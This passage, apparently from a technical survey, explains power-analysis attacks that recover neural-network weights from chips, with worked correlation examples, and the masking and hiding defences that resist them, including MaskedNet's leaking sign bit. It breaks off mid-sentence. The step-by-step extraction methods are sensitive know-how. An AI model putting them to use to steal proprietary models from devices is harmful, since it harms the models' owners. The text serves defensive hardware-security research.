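# Masking, hiding and noise countermeasures against power analysis of neural networks

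## How power measurements reveal a network's weights

Power analysis is a family of attacks that recover secret numbers from a chip by measuring the electricity it draws while it computes. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun described its statistical form, differential power analysis (DPA), in 1999, and for two decades its targets were mostly the keys of smart cards and other cryptographic devices. Since 2018 researchers have used the same methods against neural networks, whose trained weights companies treat as trade secrets. Hardware designers have responded with defences from cryptographic engineering. Masking splits each sensitive number into random pieces and computes on the pieces. Hiding makes the power signal harder to use, for instance with added noise or random timing, without changing the numbers themselves. Both require extra time, chip area or energy, and several published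 designs that use them still leak.

### Neurons, transistors and traces

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The activation function is a simple nonlinear rule. A very common one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training fixes the weights and biases. After that, the device only runs the network on new inputs, which is called inference.

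A processor usually computes the sum one input at a time, using a multiply-accumulate (MAC) operation that multiplies the input x by its weight w and adds the result to a running sum. A neuron that takes in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit needs 784 MACs. In a binarized neural network (BNN), every weight and every hidden activation is either −1 or +1, so an attacker has only two candidates for each weight. Multiplying by a weight then means adding or subtracting the input, and multiplying two binary values takes a single logic gate. According to Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, binarization saves a great deal of storage and computation but loses some accuracy, a trade-off that suits small, power-limited devices.

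Power depends on data because of the way transistors work. Nearly all digital chips use CMOS transistors, which draw extra current whenever they switch between 0 and 1. The survey by Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, gives the power spent on switching as

P = α C V² f

where α is the fraction of transistors that switch, C the electrical load they drive, V the supply voltage and f (here) the clock frequency. C, V and f barely change from one run to the next. α does change, because the numbers passing through the chip determine which wires flip.

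To see these variations, an attacker connects an oscilloscope to the supply line or holds a small electromagnetic probe over the chip. The recording of one inference, called a trace, is a long list of samples, most of them irrelevant to any given weight. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) took 24,400 samples per inference, four per clock cycle, and analysed only the first 1,000, which contained the multiplication they were targeting. A device's resistance to an attack is usually measured by the number of traces the attack needs.

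The attacker also needs a leakage model, a rule that turns a guessed value into a predicted power reading. Most papers use one of two simple rules. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1 bits in it. It fits many microcontrollers, which reset their data lines to 0 before each instruction, so that loading a value flips as many lines as the value has 1s. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits in which they differ. It fits a register in which a new value overwrites an old one, as Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) explain in *BarraCUDA*.

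### An attack on one weight, with numbers

The standard attack is correlation power analysis (CPA), though many papers on neural networks call it differential power analysis (DPA), the name of the wider family of attacks. The attacker makes guesses at a secret value, predicts the power consumption for known inputs under each guess, and keeps the guess whose predictions best match the measured traces.

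In a toy example, a neuron's weights are whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the first weight, unknown to the attacker, is 5. The attacker feeds in six inputs and measures the power as the chip stores the first product for each. To predict the power for each candidate weight, the attacker multiplies the candidate by each input and counts the 1 bits in the product. For example, candidate 3 with input 5 gives 15, or 1111 in binary, so the prediction is 4.

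| | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 9 | x = 11 | x = 13 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power (arbitrary units) | 24 | 28 | 27 | 27 | 30 | 25 | |
| Prediction if w = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.52 |
| Prediction if w = 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −0.26 |
| Prediction if w = 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | **0.95** |
| Prediction if w = 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.00 |

The last column holds Pearson's correlation coefficient. With h for the predictions, p for the readings and bars for averages, it is

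ρ = Σ(h − h̄)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on how closely the two series rise and fall together, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power a single bit uses. Here the correct weight has by far the highest correlation. Six traces are enough only because the toy readings contain so little noise; real attacks take from a few hundred traces to many millions. A real attacker also doesn't know in advance which sample of the trace to look at, so they usually compute the correlation at every sample. A peak then reveals both the weight and when the chip used it.

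The table leaves out 2, 4 and 6 because doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place without adding any 1s. This means 2 and 4 produce the same predictions as 1, and 6 produces the same predictions as 3. If the secret weight had been 3, the attack would have ended in a tie between 3 and 6.

The running sum removes such ties. Once the attacker knows that w₁ = 5, the chip next computes 5x₁ + w₂x₂, in which only w₂ is unknown. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the running sum moves from 15 to 16, 17 or 19 if w₂ is 1, 2 or 4 respectively. In binary these sums are 10000, 10001 and 10011, with one, two and three 1 bits. On a chip that leaks the Hamming distance, the change from 01111 flips five, four and three bits. The first weight has no earlier sum, so Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recommend guessing the first two weights together.

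The attacker repeats this for the neuron's remaining weights, then for the other neurons in the layer. Once the whole layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs for any input and use them as the known inputs for an attack on the next layer. However, one wrong weight makes the predicted sums wrong for the weights after it.

The attack also works on hardware that performs many additions at once, but the attacker must guess several weights together. *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* (Dubey and Aysu, 2023) describes an attack on an unprotected BNN in an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can rewire. The design added 784 weighted pixels in a tree of ten stages. A register in the first stage held one of four values, x₀ + x₁, x₀ − x₁, −x₀ + x₁ or −x₀ − x₁, depending on two secret weights. A register in the second stage depended on four weights, so there were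 sixteen possible guesses. After about 45,000 measurements, the correct guess passed the 99.99% confidence threshold.

### The usual attacker, and how weights differ from keys

Most work on protecting networks assumes roughly the attacker that Dubey and Aysu describe. The owner trains the network securely, stores the weights in protected memory inside a device, and sells the device to someone who may be hostile. The buyer can choose the device's inputs and measure its power consumption during inference. They know the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers), either because it is public or because an earlier attack revealed it. They want the exact weights and biases, perhaps to copy the product or to design inputs that make the network give wrong outputs. The attacker only observes the device; attacks that disturb the chip with lasers or a faulty clock require other defences.

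An attacker can measure power without physical access to the device. When several customers share an FPGA in the cloud, one of them can build a sensor circuit whose speed varies with the supply voltage and use it to record another customer's activity. Software can also read the energy use of some processors. Sanjaya and colleagues count software and remote attacks as the most common kind against machine learning models, though most of those in their tables recovered the architecture or the input data, not the weights.

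A stronger attacker first takes measurements from a device with known weights. Fillo and colleagues recorded 50,000 such traces on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller and built a statistical profile of its leakage. With 171 further traces, they could then recover all 32 bits of a weight in 99% of attempts. They tested only the first weight in the network, and they built the profile on the same board that they attacked, which makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it would be on a different board.

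A carefully designed system replaces a cryptographic key after limited use, but a network's weights are the product itself and stay the same for as long as the device runs that model. An attacker can therefore collect traces for days or weeks. For *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues spent ten days recording traces from a single small GPU board. A defence that only multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs therefore protects weights less than it would protect a key that changes every hour.

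Neural networks also differ from ciphers in their arithmetic. Ciphers scramble their data with exclusive-ors, substitution tables and modular arithmetic, so a slightly wrong key produces a completely different result. A neuron uses ordinary multiplication and addition, on integers in many small devices and on floating-point numbers elsewhere. Masking schemes made for ciphers have to be adapted to this arithmetic, and much of the work on protected networks consists of adapting them. Ordinary arithmetic also complicates the attack, because a nearly right weight gives nearly right predictions.

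Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated CPA with noise-free readings. The attack recovered an AES cipher key in fewer than ten traces. For an eight-layer image classifier with 16-bit floating-point weights, some recovered weights were still wrong after 150,000 traces. Candidate weights with close values often give the same running sum after rounding, and data in the deeper layers varies too little to separate the candidates. Making a copy that classifies as well as the original took far fewer traces, 5,000 for the same network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one, but 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces.

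Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device. The threat from power analysis to large models is therefore less certain than the early papers suggested. The threat is real for small networks on simple chips, with a few bits per weight and little noise, and most countermeasures were designed for such devices.

### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

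Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) began the attack on weights in *CSI NN*, using two ordinary microcontrollers, an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They removed the chips' packaging and measured electromagnetic emission, which carries much the same information as power. They identified each activation function by its timing, counted the neurons by eye in the trace, and recovered the weights using correlation power analysis (CPA) on the product w × x.

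In *CSI Neural Network*, a 2018 preprint of the work, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used 1,000 traces per experiment on the AVR and recovered weights to within 0.01. The Cortex-M3 took about twice as many measurements. One attack that seemed to have failed returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. A cryptographic key with an error is useless, but a weight with an error that small is almost as good as the original, so a defender must also prevent the attacker from recovering approximate values.

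Batina and colleagues knew of no public implementation of a neural network with any protection against such measurements. They proposed three countermeasures from cryptography but built none of them. The first was to make activation functions always take the same time, so that they could not be identified by their timing. The other two protect the weights. Shuffling runs the independent multiplications of a layer in a new random order at every inference, and masking combines the computations of every neuron with fresh random numbers. They warned that both would add a lot of overhead, partly because they need a good source of randomness.

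Researchers have since found leakage in nearly every kind of chip that runs neural networks. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) list general-purpose processors, graphics processors (GPUs), FPGAs and custom accelerators, with leakage through timing and memory access as well as power. They credit one attack, NNLeak, with extracting full models from AI accelerators, which is hard to reconcile with the more sceptical account from Qaiss and colleagues. Sanjaya and colleagues add secure enclaves, the protected areas of a processor meant to keep data even from the operating system. They describe an attack that recovered a network's parameters from inside an enclave by reading the processor's own energy counter.

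*BarraCUDA* recovered weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, even though GPUs run thousands of operations at once and each adds noise to the others. Once the traces were ready, each weight took five or six minutes to recover. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues then attacked the Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic in modern GPUs. They added up the predicted leakage of all the threads that use the same weight at the same moment, and extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network using at most a few hundred thousand traces, where *BarraCUDA* had needed millions. They also detected weight-dependent signals in the radio emission of a desktop RTX 4090 running a small language model, but did not recover the model's weights. They could pick up the card's emissions from as far as 100 cm away, through glass.

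### Masking and hiding

CPA works because a value that depends on the weight appears in the chip at a predictable moment and affects power consumption predictably. Masking removes that value, while hiding leaves it in place but makes its effect harder to see.

A masked chip splits each sensitive value into two or more random pieces, called shares, and computes on them. Suppose an 8-bit register would normally hold the running sum 15. With arithmetic masking, the chip draws a random number, say 200, and stores 200 and 71 in separate registers. Their sum is 271, which wraps round to 15 in 8 bits. With Boolean masking, which combines shares by exclusive-or, the same random number gives the shares 200 and 199. The chip draws a new random number at every inference, so each share on its own takes every value from 0 to 255 equally often, whatever the real sum is. The attacker's prediction of four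 1 bits for the number 15 no longer matches anything in the trace, and collecting more traces of the same kind does not help.

Computing on masked values is difficult because the designer needs a version of every operation f(x, w) that takes shares of x and w and produces shares of the result, without the real value appearing at any step. Addition is easy to mask because the chip can add the shares separately. An activation function is much harder because its output depends on whether a total is positive.

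With hiding, the register still holds 15, but it may do so at a different moment in each run, amid extra noise, or in a circuit that draws nearly the same power for every value. The correlation shrinks but does not quite vanish, so the attacker can compensate by collecting more traces. As a rule of thumb, a correlation ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many traces.

The literature does not always distinguish masking from hiding. Sanjaya and colleagues, for example, group both as ways of flattening the power signature. But a masked chip's power varies as much as ever. Masking only removes the link between that power and the secret, and only for an attacker who studies one share at a time. The two shares together still determine the value, so an attacker who combines the readings for both can recover it. Designers therefore state a masked circuit's order, the number of points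 in the computation that an attack can combine without defeating the protection.

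## What it means to call a protected design secure

Claims that a protected design is secure rest on three kinds of evidence: a proof that the circuit reveals nothing to an idealised attacker, a statistical test that finds no leakage in real traces, or an attempted attack that failed. A proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, but only for a small circuit and under assumptions about the physics of the chip. Tests and attempted attacks use the real chip, but their results depend on how it was measured and for how long. All such claims also depend on the order of the attack.

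### Order and noise

Suppose a masked chip holds a one-bit secret s as two random bits, called shares, s₀ and s₁, whose exclusive-or is s. It processes both shares in the same clock cycle and draws one unit of power for each share that equals 1.

| Secret | Possible shares | Power | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| s = 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

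A first-order attack, such as ordinary CPA, relies on differences in average power. Here the average is 1 whether the secret is 0 or 1, so the attack fails however many traces the attacker collects. A second-order attack uses the leakage of both shares together, here by comparing variances. If the chip processes the shares at different moments, the attacker takes two readings from each trace, subtracts from each reading its average across traces, and multiplies the results. The product averages +¼ when the secret is 0 and −¼ when it is 1. A design masked at order d needs at least d + 1 shares and should resist attacks up to order d.

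Real readings also contain noise, with a standard deviation σ. Against an unmasked bit, the attacker has to detect a difference between two averages, and the number of traces this takes grows with σ². Against two shares, the attacker has to detect a difference between two variances, which noise disturbs much more, and the number grows with σ⁴. When the noise is large compared with the signal, the general rule for the number of traces N is

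N ∝ (σ²)^(d+1)

Doubling the noise therefore multiplies the attacker's work by 4 without masking, by 16 with two shares and by 64 with three. With no noise, masking barely helps. In the table above, a single reading reveals the secret. This is why designers often combine masking with hiding.

### Proofs in the probing model

*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) traces the theory of masked circuits to the t-probing model, which Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner published in 2003. In this model, the attacker chooses any t wires in the circuit and reads their values without noise. The circuit is secure if the attacker could have produced the same readings, with the same probabilities, from random numbers alone, which means the readings contain no information about the secret.

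In the earlier example, a chip stored the running sum 15 as the shares 200 and 71. A single probe on either register reads a random number, but two probes read both shares and so reveal the sum. Two shares can therefore protect against one probe at most.

The original model leaves out several effects that occur on real chips, including glitches, which are brief wrong values that appear when signals reach a gate at different times. A glitch-extended probe accounts for glitches by giving the attacker the value on the chosen wire and every value that feeds into it, back to the last register.

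Suppose a circuit reads s₀ and s₁ from registers and computes (s₀ ⊕ r) ⊕ s₁, where ⊕ is exclusive-or and r is a fresh random bit. The output is s ⊕ r, which is random, so an ordinary probe on it reveals nothing about s. A glitch-extended probe in the same place gives the attacker s₀, r and s₁, and therefore s. The designer can fix this by storing s₀ ⊕ r in a register before the last step. The extended probe then yields only s₀ ⊕ r and s₁, which are jointly random whatever the value of s.

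A proof of this kind covers every input and any number of traces, which no measurement can do. But an exhaustive check must consider every set of t wires and every value of the shares and random bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of cases. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues note in *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* that this quickly becomes infeasible for large designs. Designers instead prove small gadgets secure and build the network from them. The *ModuloNET* proofs, for example, cover the gadgets for the activation function and the output layer, while the evidence for the whole network is a leakage test with a million traces in each of two groups.

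Gadgets that are secure individually can still form an insecure circuit when combined. For example, one popular masked AND gate needs inputs whose shares are independent of each other, and an additional register at its output before another gadget can safely use the result. Design software can also undo the protection by merging logic that the proof treats as separate. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues had to switch off several automatic optimisations when they built the masked BNN on an FPGA described in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021).

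### Leakage tests

The usual test of a complete design is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA). The evaluator picks one input, such as an image of a digit, and runs the device many times, choosing at random between that image and a new random one. At each sample of the trace, the evaluator then compares the two groups using Welch's t-score:

t = (μ_fixed − μ_random) / √( σ²_fixed / N_fixed + σ²_random / N_random )

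Here μ is a group's average power at that sample, σ² is its variance and N is the number of traces in the group. A score beyond ±4.5 counts as leakage. If the true averages are equal, chance produces such a score at about seven samples in a million. A trace with millions of samples will contain a few false alarms, so a careful evaluator repeats the test to see whether the high scores recur at the same samples. For a second-order test, the evaluator subtracts the average from each reading and squares the result before computing t.

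Whether a design passes depends heavily on the number of traces. If the two averages differ by one hundredth of the noise's standard deviation, the expected score is 0.01 × √(N/2), where N is the number of traces in each group. This gives 2.2 for 100,000 traces per group, which is a pass, and 7.1 for a million, which is a fail. In the 2021 paper, Dubey and colleagues interpret scores within ±4.5 as showing, with up to 99.99% confidence, that the traces leak nothing. That claim is too strong because the threshold limits false alarms, and the chance of missing a real leak depends on the size of the leak and the number of traces.

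The result also depends on the choice of fixed input. Suppose the fixed image puts the number 15 into an unmasked 8-bit register that leaks its Hamming weight, while the random images fill it with random bytes. The number 15 has four 1 bits, and a random byte has four on average, so the t-test would show no difference at that moment, even though CPA could easily exploit the register. A device can therefore pass TVLA and still be vulnerable to differential power analysis, contrary to the co-design paper's claim. Testing several fixed inputs makes such a coincidence less likely.

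The measurement setup can determine whether a test finds a leak, as it did for the masked BNN from 2021. Its masking was only first-order, so a second-order leak had to exist, but a second-order test of the full design found nothing in a million traces. Dubey and colleagues then tested a single masked AND gate and found no leak even in 10 million traces. When they ran 32 copies of the gate on the same inputs to strengthen the signal, the second-order leak appeared within 500,000 traces, while the first-order test still found none. The earlier second-order tests had passed only because the signal was too weak for the number of traces.

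A failed test doesn't necessarily mean an attacker can recover a weight either. TVLA varies the input and keeps the weights fixed, so it detects any dependence on the input, including harmless ones. The masked BNN exceeded the threshold while loading the image's pixels, which an attacker who chose the image already knows. Dubey and colleagues saw the same effect in their co-design paper and checked the explanation by preparing the pixel shares in advance instead of during the run. To learn whether a leak is dangerous, someone has to try to exploit it in an attack.

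### Failed attacks and guessing entropy

Dubey and colleagues did attack the co-design. They set all but eight input pixels to zero, which left 2⁸ = 256 combinations of binary weights to test, and predicted the Hamming distance at the activation function for each combination. The correct combination stood out after 6,000 traces on the unmasked version, but still didn't stand out after a million on the masked version. This is useful evidence that the masked version resists first-order CPA with that leakage model at that point in the computation, but little evidence that it resists an attacker who combines leakage from two points or chooses a better model.

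A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against a modified one. TraintoDefend, for example, trains neurons to have similar weights so that an attacker can't work out the weights from the network's answers, rather than its power use. Kurian and Aysu (2025) reported that existing attacks on it failed within a 48-hour limit. Wu, Liu and colleagues later found, in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), that the attacks could still get usable measurements of individual neurons but were sorting them into the wrong groups. With a new sorting rule, they recovered the weights and biases of every first-layer neuron, up to a scale factor, in all six networks they tested, whereas the old rule had recovered none.

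An attacker can also strengthen a power attack by first learning how the chip leaks. CPA is a non-profiled attack because the attacker assumes a leakage model. Fillo and colleagues used a profiled attack, in which they first built a statistical model from a device with known weights. Profiling is especially powerful against a masked chip if the attacker knows the random masks while building the model, because they can then learn each share's leakage separately. The threat model for *ModuloNET* excludes profiled attacks, which is a significant omission for a design on a commercial FPGA, since an attacker who knows the circuit might buy the same board and load their own network.

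Guessing entropy measures how close an attack comes to success. The attacker ranks all candidates for a secret from most to least likely, and the guessing entropy is the average rank of the correct candidate over many repeated attacks:

GE(N) = average rank of the correct candidate after N traces

For an 8-bit weight with 256 candidates, random guessing gives the correct value an average rank of 128.5, and a perfect attack gives it a rank of 1. If the average rank falls from 128 to 20, the attack has not yet found the weight, but the traces contain useful information about it that a report of "failed" would omit.

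A single binary weight has only two candidates, so its guessing entropy always lies near 1 or 1.5, and it makes more sense to rank combinations of several weights. The rank also ignores near misses, even though approximate weights can be good enough for a working copy of the network. A high success rate on single weights can still mean a low success rate on a whole neuron. If an attack recovers each weight with 99% probability, independently of the others, it gets all 784 weights of a first-layer neuron right only about once in 2,600 attempts.

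### The burden of measurement

Tests on networks rarely go far beyond a million traces, mostly because recording and analyzing them takes so long. The masked BNN from 2021 takes about 3 million clock cycles for one inference, or 122 milliseconds at 24 MHz, and the oscilloscope recorded 15 million samples per inference. Dubey and colleagues spent a week recording 2 million traces, which filled 28 TB, and a powerful desktop computer then took three days to produce one plot of t-scores. They estimated that 100 million traces, a number used in evaluations of AES, would take roughly a year.

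Researchers get around this by testing less. For later versions of the design, the same team recorded only two short windows, one covering the transition from the input layer to the first hidden layer and the other covering the output layer. For the co-design, they measured a network with 64 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which ran in 10,150 cycles with masking on. These limits are reasonable because a network repeats the same operations many times, but a leak outside the chosen windows would go unnoticed.

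An attacker has less to record than an evaluator, who has to look for leaks everywhere. The attacker needs only one leak, so they can keep just the few samples around one operation and may be able to restart the chip once that operation is over.

### Is resistance to a few million traces enough?

Dubey and colleagues argue that network designers don't need to match the 100 million traces used in AES evaluations. Attackers can also extract a network without measuring power, by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. If a few million queries are enough for that, a power defence that withstands more than a few million traces adds no protection. They therefore suggest that designers could use a masked AND gate that needs fewer resources. However, a circuit built from that gate showed detectable leakage after about 270,000 traces, well short of the few million their argument requires. This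 leakage doesn't by itself show that an attacker could recover the network's weights.

The figure of a few million comes from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020). The attack works because the output of a ReLU network follows straight lines, with a bend wherever a neuron's total passes through zero. For example, the single-neuron network f(x) = 2 × ReLU(3x − 6) has a slope of 0 below x = 2 and 6 above it. By querying on both sides of the bend, the attacker learns where the neuron switches on and the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. With many inputs, the changes in slope give the relative sizes of all the neuron's weights. The attacker then removes the recovered layer mathematically and moves on to the next. The attack extracted a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output using 2^21.5, or about 3 million, queries.

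The 2020 attack assumed a known architecture, ReLU activations, 64-bit arithmetic, freely chosen real-valued inputs and complete numerical outputs. The masked BNN takes 8-bit pixels, uses a step function instead of ReLU, and returns only the winning class. Its output changes only in jumps, which leaves no slopes to measure. So the attack does not show that a few million queries would break the network that Dubey and colleagues were protecting.

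Later work has removed some of these assumptions. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an attack on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters, though it still requires numerical outputs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the architecture of a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. Other researchers have extracted weights from labels alone. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so these attacks need many more queries. The table compares the 2020 result with figures from *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network.

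| Network | Attacker receives | Part recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, one hidden layer | Numerical output | Whole network | 3 million |
| LeNet-5 | Numerical outputs | Convolutional layers | 160 million |
| LeNet-5 | Label only | Convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| 64 inputs, four hidden layers | Label only | First layer | 21 million |
| 64 inputs, four hidden layers | Label only | Second layer | 1.8 billion |
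| 64 inputs, four hidden layers | Label only | 26 of 64 neurons in the third layer | 4.9 billion |

Depth may make label-only attacks harder still. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that some neurons are almost always switched on. The attacker has to find an input that switches such a neuron off, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. They propose recovering the missing parameters from later layers instead. Some other label-only results rely on more than labels. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, used the target's internal gradients, activations and weights during extraction, and their copies of two image classifiers still agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of predictions.

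Limited precision also hinders attackers, though less than it first seems. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja stopped the 2020 attack by rounding outputs to 32 bits. When they adapted the attack to use larger steps between queries, it worked on nearly all of their very small networks at 18 bits or more, but on only one of six at 16 bits. Low-precision arithmetic can even help an attacker. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exploited the sudden jumps that occur when a number exceeds its range and wraps round. They attacked privacy-preserving systems, not masked chips, but some masked networks also use modular arithmetic.

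Dubey and colleagues are right that a power defence need not outlast an easier attack on the same device. For a small ReLU network that returns precise numbers, withstanding a few million traces is a fair standard. For a device that returns only labels, the published query attacks suggest a standard of at least tens of millions, but these attacks can need more queries than a slow chip can answer. At 122 milliseconds per inference, 1.8 billion queries would take seven years. A better standard in that case would be the number of inferences an attacker can run while the model is still worth stealing. The masked BNN can run about 260 million inferences a year, more than 80 times the 3 million traces in the longest test that Dubey and colleagues report for any version of the design.

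## Arithmetic masking and the leaking sign bit

The first masked neural network fell far short of withstanding a few million traces, as its own designers broke part of it with 3,700. They had used arithmetic masking, which looks ideal because nearly all of a neuron's work is addition.

Masking an input a with a random number r gives the shares r and a − r. The neuron's weighted sum then splits in two:

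w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ = [w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ] + [w₁(a₁ − r₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ − rₙ)]

The chip can compute each bracket separately, with the same kind of adders as before, and bring the two together only at the end. Here is a neuron with three inputs and binary weights:

| Input a | Weight w | Share r | Share a − r | w × r | w × (a − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +1 | 90 | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| 50 | −1 | 130 | −80 | −130 | 80 |
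| 120 | +1 | 33 | 87 | 33 | 87 |
| **Sum** | | | | **−7** | **277** |

Without masking, the neuron would compute 200 − 50 + 120 = 270, and the two sums, −7 and 277, add up to the same total. On the next run the random numbers might be 14, 201 and 250, making the two sums 63 and 207. An attacker using CPA predicts running sums of 200, 150 and 270 for the correct weights, but the chip no longer computes them. Masking requires a second pass through the adders and a random byte for each input.

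### The sign of a share

The problem starts with the negative number in the table, −80. Cryptographers use arithmetic masking with numbers that wrap round. For example, in *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues define the shares modulo 2ᵏ, where k is the number of bits, so no share is negative. A neural network normally uses ordinary integers, so a − r is negative whenever r is larger than a.

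Suppose a is a pixel value from 0 to 255, and r is equally likely to be any number in that range. Of the 256 possible values of r, a + 1 are no larger than a, so

P(a − r ≥ 0) = (a + 1) / 256

For a = 200 the probability is 201/256, and for a = 50 it is 51/256. The chip stores a number's sign in its highest bit, which is 1 for negative numbers. This bit therefore depends on the size of the input, even though r is perfectly random.

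An attacker who chose the input already knows its size and wants to learn the weight. The sign bit reveals the weight too, because a weight of −1 reverses the sign of a − r. The table gives the probability that w × (a − r) is zero or positive.

| | a = 200 | a = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| w = +1 | 201/256 (79%) | 51/256 (20%) |
| w = −1 | 56/256 (22%) | 206/256 (80%) |

The weight is +1 if the sign bit is usually 0 for bright pixels and 1 for dark ones, and −1 if the pattern is reversed. The attacker again has a prediction that depends on the weight and the known input, which is all first-order CPA requires.

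Subtraction modulo 256 doesn't have this flaw, because every result from 0 to 255 is equally likely for any value of a. For example, 50 − 130 becomes 176 instead of −80. In binary, 176 is 10110000 and −80 is 110110000, which is the same eight bits with a sign bit in front. The lower eight bits of an ordinary difference are therefore as safe as the modular result, and the leak comes from the sign bit.

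*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) rejects two other ways of choosing the shares. Using a + r instead of a − r leaks in much the same way, because a large input is more likely to push the sum past 255 and into a ninth bit. Shifting the range of r for each input would keep a − r evenly spread from −128 to 127, but r would then rise and fall with a.

A wider random number would shrink the leak but not remove it. If r had 16 bits, the two probabilities would be 201/65,536 and 51/65,536, and the gap between them would be 256 times smaller. The number of traces an attack needs usually grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it would need about 65,000 times as many. However, the adders would have to be wider throughout the tree, and the chip would need twice as many random bits.

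### MaskedNet, part by part

MaskedNet is a binarized network on an FPGA that recognises handwritten digits using 784 input pixels, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs. A pipelined tree of adders takes in all of a neuron's inputs at once and can start on a new neuron every clock cycle. Dubey and colleagues kept this structure in the masked version but ran the tree once for each share. The random shares go through first, and the chip stores their sums while the differences a − r follow.

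The designers protected the sign bit with hiding, computing it in wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL), which represents each bit by a pair of wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite. At the start of each clock cycle, both wires drop to 0. Exactly one then rises to 1, whatever the bit's value, so the number of switching wires stays the same. Without the drop to 0, the wires would switch and draw power only when the bit changed. In practice, the two wires differ slightly in length and electrical load, so a small difference in power remains. Ordinary adders compute all the other bits.

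The activation function depends on the sign of the neuron's total, which the chip has to find without adding the two shares. The signs of the shares alone don't determine it. In the example above, one sum was −7 and the other 277, so the sign of the total depends on which is further from zero. MaskedNet computes only the carries of the addition, starting from the lowest bit, and keeps each carry masked with a fresh random bit.

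The chip computes the sign of the total with a chain of 19 look-up tables (LUTs), the small programmable tables from which an FPGA builds its logic. Nineteen bits are enough because 784 pixels of 255 add up to 199,920, which fits in 18 bits plus a sign. The lowest bits of the shares −7 and 277 are both 1, so the first carry is 1. If the random bit is also 1, the first table outputs that bit and the masked carry, 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The next table takes these two outputs, the next bit of each share and a new random bit. Both share bits are now 0, so the true carry is 0, and with a random bit of 1 the table outputs 1 and 1. After the last step, the chip has the sign as two Boolean shares.

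Each table receives bits from both shares, along with a masked carry and its mask, so a glitch-extended probe on the table's output would read enough to unmask the carry. The design is safe only if each table acts as an indivisible step, with no glitches inside it. To make this more plausible, Dubey and colleagues fitted each output function into one LUT and stored each result in a register. They relied on measurements for the remaining evidence of safety.

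Finding the sign still takes a lot of computation in newer designs. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used look-up tables for this step in a software implementation of a masked BNN, and improved performance by 42% over the best earlier software masking.

The activations leave the sign function as Boolean shares, but the adder tree needs arithmetic ones. Before converting them, MaskedNet multiplies each activation by its weight, using an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. If the activation's shares are a₁ and a₂, the chip has to apply the weight to only one of them:

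(a₁ ⊕ a₂) XNOR w = (a₁ XNOR w) ⊕ a₂

For example, an activation of +1, which the chip writes as 1, might have the shares 0 and 1. A weight of −1, written as 0, turns the first share into 1. The shares are now 1 and 1, which combine to 0, or −1, the correct product.

Another set of look-up tables takes these weighted activations in pairs. The sum of a pair is −2, 0 or 2. Each table draws a random R from −2, −1, 0 and 1, and outputs R and the sum minus R as arithmetic shares. With so few random values and no wrapping, the second share is a poor mask:

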